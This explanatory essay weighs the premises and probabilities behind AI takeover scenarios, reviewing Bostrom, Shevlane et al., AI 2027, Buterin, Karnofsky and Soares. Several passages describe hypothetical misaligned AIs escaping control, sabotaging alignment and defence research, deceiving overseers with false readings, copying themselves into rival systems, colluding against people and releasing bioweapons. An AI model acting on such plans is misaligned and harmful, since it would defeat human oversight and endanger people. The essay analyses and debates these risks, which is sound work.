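# The Premises Behind AI Takeover Scenarios and Their Joint Probability

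## What a takeover scenario has to assume

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain irreversible control over human affairs, whether or not anyone dies. Writers on AI risk have usually presented it as a story in which a system much more capable than its makers escapes their control, acquires a decisive tool, and uses it. The tools that recur in these stories are nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery), biological weapons, hacking, robots, and the manipulation of people.

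Every AI takeover scenario rests on assumptions, and much of the disagreement about AI risk concerns how many of them have to be true at once. Sceptics count the assumptions and conclude that the scenario is improbable. Their opponents reply that an AI would need only one or two of its tools to work.

Public debate about AI takeover mostly centres on a single number, "P(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected some of these figures, from the 10 to 20% of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to the 99.99% of the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some people mean extinction by "doom", while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society, so two people who give the same number may disagree about what is likely to happen. Hinton calls such estimates gut feeling.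 Considering the premises one at a time at least makes it possible to see which ones people disagree about.

### Motive and means

The premises concern either motive or means. A premise about motive is a claim that an AI system would want to take power from people or kill them. That motive matters only if somebody builds a sufficiently capable system, the system is misaligned (its goals conflict with what its developers and users intend), and it acts on those goals. A premise about means is a claim that some tool of takeover is available to an AI.

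People who test AI models already separate capability from motive. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) recommends that developers measure both whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it has the propensity to do so. Signs of propensity include pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave the model, resisting shutdown, and colluding with other AI systems against people. The paper also proposes a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming the model is misaligned or someone misuses it. The rule deliberately sets the probability of motive to one. That makes sense for a company choosing its safeguards, but estimating how likely a takeover is requires the actual probability of motive.

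People can also supply the motive. A terrorist who uses an AI to design a weapon has his own reasons, so the AI need not want anything. The premise about motive is then much easier to grant, since such people exist. But the likely result also changes, because a terrorist can kill a great many people without any AI system ending up in charge.

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, judged that current systems could not bring about a loss of human control. According to Computer Weekly, it also found too little evidence to tell when or how they might become able to. Axios reported that systems would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. Nearly all of these are means, but none is a weapon,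 which is a change from early work on the subject.

### How the lists of tools grew

For some years the literature relied on one worked example. It came from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), who was then at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). He imagined an AI that orders custom proteins by mail and uses them as a first step towards building nanotechnology. Readers remembered the example even though he offered it as his own guess and thought he might find a better one with enough time to think.

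By 2014 MIRI wanted alternatives, so Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, had his colleague Katja Grace ask for them on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place. In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* (2014), Grace asked how an AI on an internet-connected computer might gain control of substantial physical resources or manufacturing. She wanted routes that ordinary scientists would find plausible with the technology of the next 15 years, so preferably with little advanced nanotechnology.

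The replies ranged widely. In one, the AI breaks into computers, searches them for passwords and software signing keys, and sends out a malicious update from a large software company. In another, it gets rich by running an honest and very successful business. In a third, it hides deadly pathogens around the world and blackmails everyone.

Other readers criticised the exercise. One complained that without a stated level of technology and set of abilities, the post was a request for horror stories. Another proposed limiting the AI to skills that some human has had, but letting it work without mistakes or fatigue and on many things at once. A commenter also distinguished sabotage from control, noting that the Stuxnet computer worm had reportedly wrecked a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but nobody could have used it to make Iran's nuclear programme build bombs for them. A member of MIRI's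 own staff objected that such stories draw attention to vivid but unlikely scenarios.

In *Project guide* (2014), Grace and Muehlhauser gave two reasons for wanting the list. Knowing specific routes would help people block them, or would show that blocking them was hopeless. They also expected people to take the risk more seriously if they could see conceivable scenarios. The second reason is fair, but it means that persuasion was one purpose of these lists from early on, and a scenario can persuade without being probable.

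Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took a more abstract approach in *Superintelligence* (2014). The title refers to AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Instead of weapons, he listed six "cognitive superpowers", which Grace summarised for a reading group in *Superintelligence 8* (2014): improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do in combination. Bostrom also thought that one strength could produce others. For example, an AI skilled at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked. If he is right, the means of takeover are not independent of one another.

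The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, doubted the assumption behind the whole list that greater intelligence leads to power. Bostrom had argued that a small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse.

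*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) collects several dozen scenarios and sorts them by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the disaster. They argue that different catastrophes dominate at different levels of power, and that some don't require superintelligence. For example, a computer virus with narrow skills could do global damage if it could reach enough dangerous hardware. They deliberately left some scenarios out for fear of giving terrorists ideas, so the published lists omit some known scenarios as well as those nobody has thought of.

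Five years later Shevlane and colleagues produced the list that testers now know best, with nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it)
- self-proliferation (escaping, earning money and running copies of itself)

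According to the paper, the riskiest cases are likely to combine several of these nine capabilities. It counts tens of thousands of deaths as "extreme" harm, a threshold far below a takeover. Campaigners have since built a website, TakeOverBench, that tracks AI progress on all nine.

Hacking and manipulation appear both on this list and among Bostrom's superpowers. Nanotechnology is no longer a separate item and is covered, at most, by discoveries that "unlock novel weapons". Neither list includes robotics. That omission is natural in a paper about testing language models, but an AI would need some way to get physical work done to stay in power.

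### What "easy" means

Takeover scenarios have to assume that the tool the AI uses is easy to get, which a list of possible tools does not show. The AI must be able to get it within months, with few failed experiments, with few human helpers who know what they are helping with, and before anyone stops the AI.

Time matters because, while a plan is under way, developers replace their models and defenders repair the weaknesses they find. Experiments matter because each one needs equipment and leaves traces, and thinking harder may reduce their number but cannot always eliminate them. Shevlane and colleagues list, under long-horizon planning, the ability to make plans that hold up in new settings without much trial and error, which an AI would need to meet this condition. Only helpers who know about the plan count, because they can refuse to take part or report it. Someone who does an odd job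 for an anonymous employer online supplies labour but poses little danger to the plan. Detection matters only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it.

A plan can be easy on some of these conditions and hard on others, as a surprise party for forty guests shows. A competent host can arrange one in a week without a rehearsal, so it takes little time and no experiments. But it is hard to keep secret, because all forty guests have to know, any of them can let it slip, and the person it is for may live in the house. The baker can help without endangering the secret, knowing only that somebody ordered a cake.

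An AI might also give up one condition to satisfy another. In the replies to the *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, one reader argued that an AI which expects to be destroyed if discovered would avoid quick, risky plans and build up its position slowly. Another imagined it waiting fifty years for the technology it wanted. A takeover scenario could therefore include a tool that takes decades, but it would have to assume that the AI stays hidden or trusted for all of that time, while people have just as long to find out what they have built.

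### Mass death, takeover and extinction

The premises a scenario needs also depend on how it ends. Mass death is the least demanding outcome, though the threshold for it is a matter of convention. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites one proposal that counts 10 million deaths as a global catastrophe and another that starts at 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. To reach either threshold, one weapon has to work once, and the AI need not survive the aftermath. Even a failed takeover attempt could cause that many deaths.

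A takeover requires lasting control, so the AI's hardware has to keep running. That takes either infrastructure that sustains itself (power, chips, repair and manufacturing that need no human labour) or people who go on doing the work. A takeover doesn't require killing anyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt suggests that sparing people might even help an AI keep human allies through a transitional period. A less powerful AI is less likely to take over, but he expects it to kill more people if it does, because it would have a harder time ensuring victory by other means.

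Greenblatt's definition is narrower than the one based on lasting control. He counts only cases where misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and he excludes power gained through deals with people that the AIs largely honour. The AI that got rich in honest business would fall outside his definition, but it would meet the broader one if people could never take back what they had sold.

Causing human extinction by direct attack would be very hard, because it means killing every human being. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), an opinion piece in Scientific American by Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team looked at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and concluded that launching all of the world's 12,000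 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They did not rule extinction out. A combination of pathogens could perhaps be almost totally lethal, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases could also make the planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team found that an AI could cause human extinction only if it did all four of these things: adopt extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support.

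The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an AI already in control would have no reason to hurry and no need for advanced technology. Past genocides show what a government can do with simple tools to a population in its power. This is correct, but it assumes the AI already has control, and gaining control is the hard part of most scenarios. Vermeer's team asked how an AI could kill everyone against resistance, whereas the Observatory's reply concerns what happens after resistance has ended, when the means hardly matter and the outcome depends almost entirely on what the AI wants.

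Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction, given a takeover, at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which brings expected deaths to roughly half of humanity. The largest danger in his account is industrial expansion by AIs that are indifferent to people. Because keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of the resources such AIs could eventually reach, he thinks a slight preference for doing so would often be enough, and he considers at least a slight preference about 85% likely. A reader who accepted the outline of the argument put the likelihood of such a preference no higher than 10 to 15%. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and the exchange gives an outsider little basis for choosing between the two figures.

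### Multiplying and subtracting

Greenblatt's 25% is a conditional probability: the probability of one claim given that another is true. To get the chance that two premises both hold, multiply the probability of the first by the conditional probability of the second:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

For the chance that at least one holds, work out the chance that both fail and subtract it from one:

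P(A or B) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B given not A)

Suppose that A and B are independent claims about two tools an AI might use, and that each has a 50% chance of being true. If the AI needs both tools, both claims must be true, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If either tool is enough, at least one claim must be true, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion needs all its premises, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. Takeover scenarios usually mix the two. They require both a motive and the means, but any one of several routes can supply the means. A route is a set of premises about means that would together suffice for a takeover, so every tool in it is needed.

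Now suppose that the tools tend to come together, as Bostrom's remark about one skill producing others suggests. Each still has a 50% chance of working overall, but if the first works, the second works with 80% probability, and if the first fails, the second fails with 80% probability. The chance that both work rises to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and the chance that at least one works falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. A link between the tools therefore makes a scenario more likely if it needs both of them and less likely if it needs only one.

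## The case that a takeover needs too many things at once

Sceptics about AI takeover often grant that any one premise might be true, but argue that a takeover is unlikely because it requires all the premises to be true together. An AI would have to want power over people, be able to take it, avoid giving itself away in a failed attempt, and beat other AIs as well as people.

### Motive and ability as separate targets

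In 2023 a computational physicist made this case in what he called the bullseye framework. He was answering an older argument that very few of the AIs people could build would have goals compatible with human survival, and that developers are therefore aiming at a tiny target and will probably miss. He replied that developers shape AIs over many rounds and discard the ones that behave badly, rather than drawing them at random.

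He also pointed to another target. Very few of all possible AIs could defeat humanity, just as none of the eight billion people now alive could do it. Developers might therefore learn to make AIs safe before they make any that could take over. Combining motive with ability gives four outcomes:

| | Does not want to take over | Wants to take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannot take over** | Flawed tool | Warning shot |
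| **Can take over** | Friendly superman | Extinction or enslavement |

The physicist warned that motive and ability may be correlated, because a weak AI might not want to try if it correctly expects to lose. The good behaviour of weak AIs is therefore poor evidence about strong ones. Suppose 10% of AIs have the motive and 10% have the ability. Then 1% have both if the two are independent, but 10% have both if every AI with the ability also has the motive.

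He had several reasons to think the ability would be rare. People hold nearly all the world's resources, can fight without computers or electricity, and can inspect or delete an AI at any time before it rebels. He also expected AIs to have bugs, as all complex software does. Training removes the flaws that make an AI worse at its job but may leave others, just as Bobby Fischer could believe conspiracy theories without playing worse chess. Finally, he thought every plan for world domination would include steps that required experiments, however much computation the AI had.

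One reader objected that an AI's job may be good practice for a takeover. Companies want AIs that can plan strategy, run large organisations, secure computer networks and persuade people to do things, so they have a strong incentive to remove flaws in those skills. This weakens the analogy with Fischer a good deal. The sceptic can still point to flaws that would show up only in an actual takeover attempt, which nobody would let an AI rehearse.

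The physicist was less sure about motive, but he doubted that AIs would pursue one goal without limit. An AI with the goal of making a reasonable number of paperclips in a reasonable time has no reason to conquer the world.

### Failed attempts, rivals and specialists

An AI that wants to take over but lacks the ability may try anyway and fail. Such a warning shot would lead people to watch for the tactics it used, and would bring more money and better data to safety research. The next AI would then be less likely to want a takeover, and a takeover would be harder to carry out.

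The physicist illustrated this with invented odds. At first, each AI has a one-in-a-million chance of being friendly and a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to take over, so almost all are potential warning shots. After some of these rebel, new designs raise the odds of friendliness to one in a thousand, and later to one in two. The odds of being able to take over stay at one in a billion because closer monitoring cancels out each gain in the AIs' power.

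The argument depends on that last assumption. A critic disagreed, arguing that if one AI fails to end the world, people will build a more capable one. The physicist answered that people win if a takeover gets harder faster than AIs get better. He is right that the outcome depends on this, but his example assumes that a takeover does get harder faster. People would also have to recognise a failed takeover attempt as such and respond to it.

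The physicist argued that competition would push some AIs to attack before they were ready, because an AI that waits may face a newer, stronger AI with different goals. Another reader doubted that such an early attack would be a useful warning. If the AI expects its successors to be misaligned too, people have very little time to act on the warning, and if it expects them to be aligned, people hardly need one. This reply overlooks successors whose goals are not yet settled, which a warning could help people improve.

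The physicist also questioned whether one system would have all the skills a takeover needs. Olympic triathletes do not usually hold the titles in swimming, cycling or running, and a team of three specialists would beat the best triathlete in a relay. In 2023 ChatGPT played chess far worse than dedicated chess programs. The best AI might therefore be a fairly ordinary manager of many specialised systems, and people could replace it if it rebelled.

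A reader replied that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 in nearly everything at once, which people rarely do from one year to the next. Another reader compared this to a child growing up, since everyone improves between ten and twenty, yet adults still specialise. A general AI could be better than every human at everything and still be worse than some specialised AI at each task. Specialisation would then protect people only if the specialised AIs were on their side.

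### What intelligence cannot hurry

Another sceptic complained in 2022 that takeover stories, in which AIs did decades of research in months, skip the practical work. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, yet scientific and economic progress has not clearly accelerated. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered the board game Go within about a day by playing against itself, but Go has fixed rules and players can see the whole board, and a scientist cannot learn chemistry through self-play.

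One reply pointed to industries where costs fall predictably as investment accumulates, and to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It also argued that a society of AIs would exchange ideas much faster than people do, so even ideas that need time to mature would mature sooner. These are good points about fields where the data already exist. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that took people decades to work out in laboratories, but an AI inventing a new weapon might have no such data.

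The sceptic's second obstacle was manufacturing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. A secret weapon would also have to work the first time the AI used it, so the AI would need to test it beforehand. These peacetime projects may overstate the delay, since the Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years. Most of its workers did not know what they were making, so a large project can succeed with few people who know its purpose. However, the Manhattan Project had a government to pay for it and guard it.

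The last obstacle was controlling people. Napoleon and Hitler won followers partly through personal presence, which an AI communicating by text or video might lack. If it used a human front man, it would depend on him. Governments could freeze its accounts and blockade any territory it held. Vladimir Putin has far more power than a newly escaped AI would have, and he still struggles to impose his will.

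These difficulties are serious for an AI that seizes power from outside, but they matter much less if governments and companies hand it the money, factories and authority.

### How *AI 2027* ends

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, takes this second path. It describes an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, that automates AI research and pulls ahead of its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's forecast as a story. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI, though their median estimates were later.

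The turning point in *AI 2027* comes when researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging their alignment work. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In one ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 makes itself so useful that company leaders and senior officials give it more and more authority, so it never needs to break out of its data centre. In the other ending, the company slows down and people stay in control.

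Already in control of the world, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then, in mid-2030, it decides that people are in the way. It releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until almost everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

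### Buterin's reply

Three months later, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised this ending in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He set aside whether superhuman AI would arrive so soon and whether it would be dangerous by default.

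He called the biological, cyber and persuasion steps each "far from a slam-dunk". Against biological weapons he proposed cleaner air, tests that detect infection within hours, and better ways of strengthening the immune system. He suggested, as a rough guide, that these might cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 when combined. In a population without immunity, each person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, would infect about 12 to 18 others. Dividing that by 18 gives one or less, so measles would stop spreading.

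But the defences have to work together. If tests missed an engineered virus, the factor would fall from 18 to 6, and a disease as contagious as measles would spread again. Buterin expected continuous genetic sequencing of the environment to detect even unknown viruses. He conceded that his measures would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which natural defences might not recognise), but he thought neither could bring about the sudden, complete victory in the scenario.

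Buterin argued that defenders will eventually have the advantage in hacking. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug-finder, the attacker will find many bugs, but once everyone has one, developers can find the bugs before releasing the software. He expected some flaws to survive, mostly in software where security matters little or where it is hard to work out what people want, but not in the systems that keep people alive. His evidence included a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey produced by an AI research tool, and he admitted that he was more optimistic than most experts. His better argument was that if the scenario's hundred million superintelligent copies, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, cannot write secure code, then superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

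Buterin's answer to superhuman persuasion was to give people AIs of their own. Each person's AI would be slightly weaker than the persuader but loyal to that person, and would check what the persuader said. Giving one to everybody would take too long, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and key people in companies.

Buterin thought a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position, though he did not claim that people would win such a war outright. He said his defences would work only if Consensus-1 did not control all the police and other physical security forces, could not hack every region's defences at once, and did not control information so completely that nobody bothered to defend themselves. So the case for defence also requires several things to be true at once. If each of these three conditions had a 70% chance of holding,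 independently of the others, the chance of all three holding would be only about 34%.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepted that a friendly AI company could block any particular line of attack if it prepared in time, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario. But he denied that any friendly rival would be left. He imagined OpenBrain buying, absorbing or crushing its competitors in 2028, so that nearly all the new technology would come from misaligned AIs in two centres of power, one American and one Chinese. In the scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, which rules out the personal AI advisers Buterin proposed.

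Kokotajlo also distinguished between preventing a sudden massacre and winning a war. Secure networks might save France from a surprise attack, but France would still have to defeat armies of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. This limits Buterin's argument, because the AI in *AI 2027* has largely taken over before it releases any virus. Better air filters could therefore make extinction less likely without preventing the takeover.

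Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made a related objection in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. In the scenario, the best AIs are all allies, and people would rely on them to invent the defences. If one of these inventions threatened the takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski added that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any humans can think of. The sabotage point is more useful, because one can at least ask whether anyone would notice.

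Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of rapid AI progress, thought that employees might be able to tell if an AI was withholding good ideas for defensive projects. They could ask the AI for the fifty most promising projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts found a good idea the AI had missed, that would be evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again. Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on what an honest list would contain. Many people would like OpenAI to do more to prevent a concentration of power, yet its failure to adopt their favourite reforms does not convince everyone that it is acting in bad faith. An AI could likewise fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it.

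Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that a company has far more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences built, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it. Davidson thought it unlikely that OpenBrain would go to so much trouble. Kokotajlo and Davidson ended up closer to agreeing that people could probably catch some sabotage, but only if they were already looking for it.

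Eliezer Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about whether people would build defences at all. He asked where the AI was that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it in advance. He also observed that even Covid-19 had not led governments to stop laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous.

### How many leading AIs

Much of the disagreement depends on how many AIs are among the most capable and whose side they are on. Buterin has to assume at least two, with one of them close behind the leader, willing to help people, and controlled by someone who will use it. Kokotajlo's argument works with a single AI, or with several if all of them are misaligned and prefer a deal with one another to a deal with people.

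Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead would probably be too great for rivals to counter, and said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Davidson replied that factories, robots and other physical infrastructure take years to roll out, so a friendly AI six months behind would still have time to act. If he is right, it matters less whether every laboratory solves alignment, as long as one does. His argument is weaker if the leader's advantage comes all at once. An interview with Buterin by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, opens with that worst case, in which somebody makes one great leap, such as nanotechnology, and uses it to find every other improvement before anyone else can.

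AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a sequel from Kokotajlo's group, begins by observing that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. It puts two American rivals one month behind OpenBrain. That would satisfy Kokotajlo's condition about how close the rivals are, but at least one of the companies must also have an aligned AI, and he expected the extra alignment work to delay a company by more than three months.

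Having more companies makes it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment, and also that at least one fails. Suppose there are three companies, each with a 20% chance of building an aligned AI. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%, and the chance that at least one fails is about 99%. If they all use the same methods and so succeed or fail together, the chance of a success is only 20%. Demski suspected that reality was closer to this last case, because even a thousand companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

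Several misaligned AIs might also join forces. Finnveden thought they would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the proceeds. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead, since any one AI could expose the others and people could offer it a reward backed by laws they intended to keep. Finnveden put the chance that people would offer enough below 50%, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people could never verify or enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them.

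The AI Futures Project sequel includes both kinds of alliance. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and allies with DeepCent's misaligned AI. An American rival, Elara-3, is aligned, partly because the scenario's main writer is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. The two misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they bargain instead. Elara-3 tells the White House about their offer, and the government accepts it. People keep the Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, and the misaligned AIs get the other three quarters.

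## The case that one workable route is enough

Writers who expect an AI takeover think the sceptics are multiplying the wrong probabilities, because an AI would need only one plan to work, so people would have to stop every plan.

### Soares's model

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, then one of the leaders of MIRI, answered readers who thought he was predicting an oddly specific disaster. He wrote that survival is the specific outcome and that most futures with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, end in ruin.

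His model lists more than a dozen things that have to go right. Some concern the state of the world. There must be a way to use AGI that keeps the world from being destroyed, a leading organisation must know of it and accept it, and that organisation must have enough time to make its system safe. Others concern research. People must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The rest concern the organisation. Its managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

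On this account, humanity survives only if several things all go right, so the sceptics' method of multiplying probabilities lowers the estimate for survival. If humanity needed three independent successes, each with a 50% chance, its chance of survival would be 12.5%. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting deliberate misuse.

He did not get this figure by multiplying. He granted that the successes are correlated, because a civilisation that can solve one problem can probably solve others. He also granted that some successes would make others unnecessary, as when a very good technical solution rescues a badly run organisation. However long the list grew, he wrote, the chance of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. He thought that chance was small, and cited the American government's handling of Covid-19.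 Most of the model therefore depends on a single judgement about competence, and a reader who disagrees with it need not accept the 90%.

Weapons hardly appear in the list. The alternatives are ways for alignment or institutions to fail, and the model assumes that a misaligned AGI would then defeat humanity. One reader complained that this premise was missing. Another commenter defended it by arguing that human intelligence is easy to surpass. They noted that evolution never selected people for science, that people cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads in a second, and that a Go program overtook 2,500 years of human play within days. The commenter called the Go result a strong hint, not a proof. It is evidence that AIs will out-think people, but winning a war against humanity also takes resources.

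### Strength in numbers

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, defends the premise that Soares left out. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked readers to suppose that, for some unexplained reason, people keep building AIs that cooperate to overthrow them. Each AI can do what a capable person could do working remotely from a computer, but none is superintelligent.

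His numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing AI would need. He assumed that training the first such system takes 10^30 elementary calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. Whoever trained the system could then use the same computing power to run copies of it:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. By Karnofsky's count, this is more than a thousand times Google's staff and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so he thought their number might quickly reach billions.

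The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power each one needs to run, and Karnofsky assumed about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Her central figure would give about 30 million copies with the same training run. He noted that using her central estimates throughout would give a larger population, though at a later date. In either case, the AIs would be a very large workforce.

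Because people can turn off the servers they own, Karnofsky argued, the AIs would acquire what he called a headquarters. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or exploit security holes to use a company's computers while the machines appeared to be doing their normal work. They could then make money, build factories and design weapons, until governments hesitated to attack them, much as governments hesitate to attack many small countries. Limiting the number of AIs would not remove the danger, because a single escaped AI could rent computers and copy itself.

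This argument does not assume nanotechnology or superintelligence. It still assumes that AIs can hack or manipulate, either of which might be enough, and that they cooperate with one another. Karnofsky accepted that AIs belonging to different companies and governments might keep each other in check if they did not cooperate. His 300 million AI workers are therefore a threat only if few of them side with people, and Davidson and Finnveden disagreed about whether that would be the case.

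### Ordinary weapons

Another writer argued from weapons that already exist, saying the danger looks more like Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, than like Skynet, the computer network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The Spanish defeated the Aztecs by ordinary means: sieges, steel, gunpowder and resistance to disease. People have killed about 80% of all chimpanzees in a century, mostly without trying and despite laws against it.

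The writer's example begins with an AI that advises a technology company whose staff do not understand it. The AI secretly installs copies of itself in rival companies' systems, helps to design robots that every major power adopts, and waits until the economy can run without human labour. It would control what its overseers saw on their screens, much as Stuxnet fed false readings to Iranian technicians. This might take twenty years. By the end, killing people would be easier than the earlier steps, and the AI could use a virus, armed drones or household robots with kitchen knives.

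Showing that nanotechnology is impossible would not refute this story. The writer also allows that rival companies' AIs might join in without any hacking, and that the whole process might take days instead of years. But the AI still needs robots to run the economy, and it has to deceive people until those robots are in place.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares defend a more general claim, that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will get what it wants. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, illustrates this with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. An ordinary player can't predict Stockfish's moves, since that would require playing as well as Stockfish, but can easily predict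 that it will win. Showing that one particular plan would fail therefore proves little, because the AI would have a better plan than the one we thought of.

The comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, a blogger and amateur player rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14, rated about 3550, with some of Stockfish's pieces removed. With equal pieces, the ratings imply that titotal would win one game in 1.3 million. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops removed, each side won two of the four games. With only a rook removed, titotal needed about fifty games to win once.

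So a chess player with enough extra material can beat a far better one. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* gives the extreme case of a superintelligence that has only a king and pawns against a full set. It loses even to a mediocre player, because no winning plan exists from that position.

More recent games suggest that the advantage needed is larger than titotal's results imply. Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will answer perfectly, which is a poor way to play from a losing position. The makers of another program, Leela, built versions of it for playing with missing pieces against fallible people. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a prize contest in which one of these versions started without a rook. Its opponents ranged from good club players to an international master. It won 18 games, drew 8 and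 lost 5, although it moved quickly and played up to a dozen games at once on a home computer.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a person would need about the strength of an international master to break even in fast games against Leela when it plays without its queen. An amateur like titotal would probably lose such a game. How much of an advantage people need therefore depends on how well their opponent has learned to exploit human mistakes, and nobody knows how well a future AI will have learned to do so.

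Chess, like Go, is also much simpler than the real world. titotal acknowledged that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would mostly favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. But people might have a much bigger advantage than an extra queen, since they could begin with all the world's armies and control of the power supply to the AI's computers. In titotal's words, it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". A reader objected that a clever AI would not let anyone discover the conflict until it was sure of winning. If so, the outcome depends on how much people still control when the fight begins, which depends on how early they detect it.

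### Whether anything could refute the claim

If a sceptic rules out nanotechnology, a believer in the better plan can turn to biology, and if the sceptic rules that out too, to a method nobody has thought of. No list of impossible methods can therefore refute the claim. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize and so have an interest in the outcome, make a related criticism of the book. They object mainly to its theory of AI motives, which they say predicts how future superintelligences will behave but makes no testable predictions about the AIs that people can study now.

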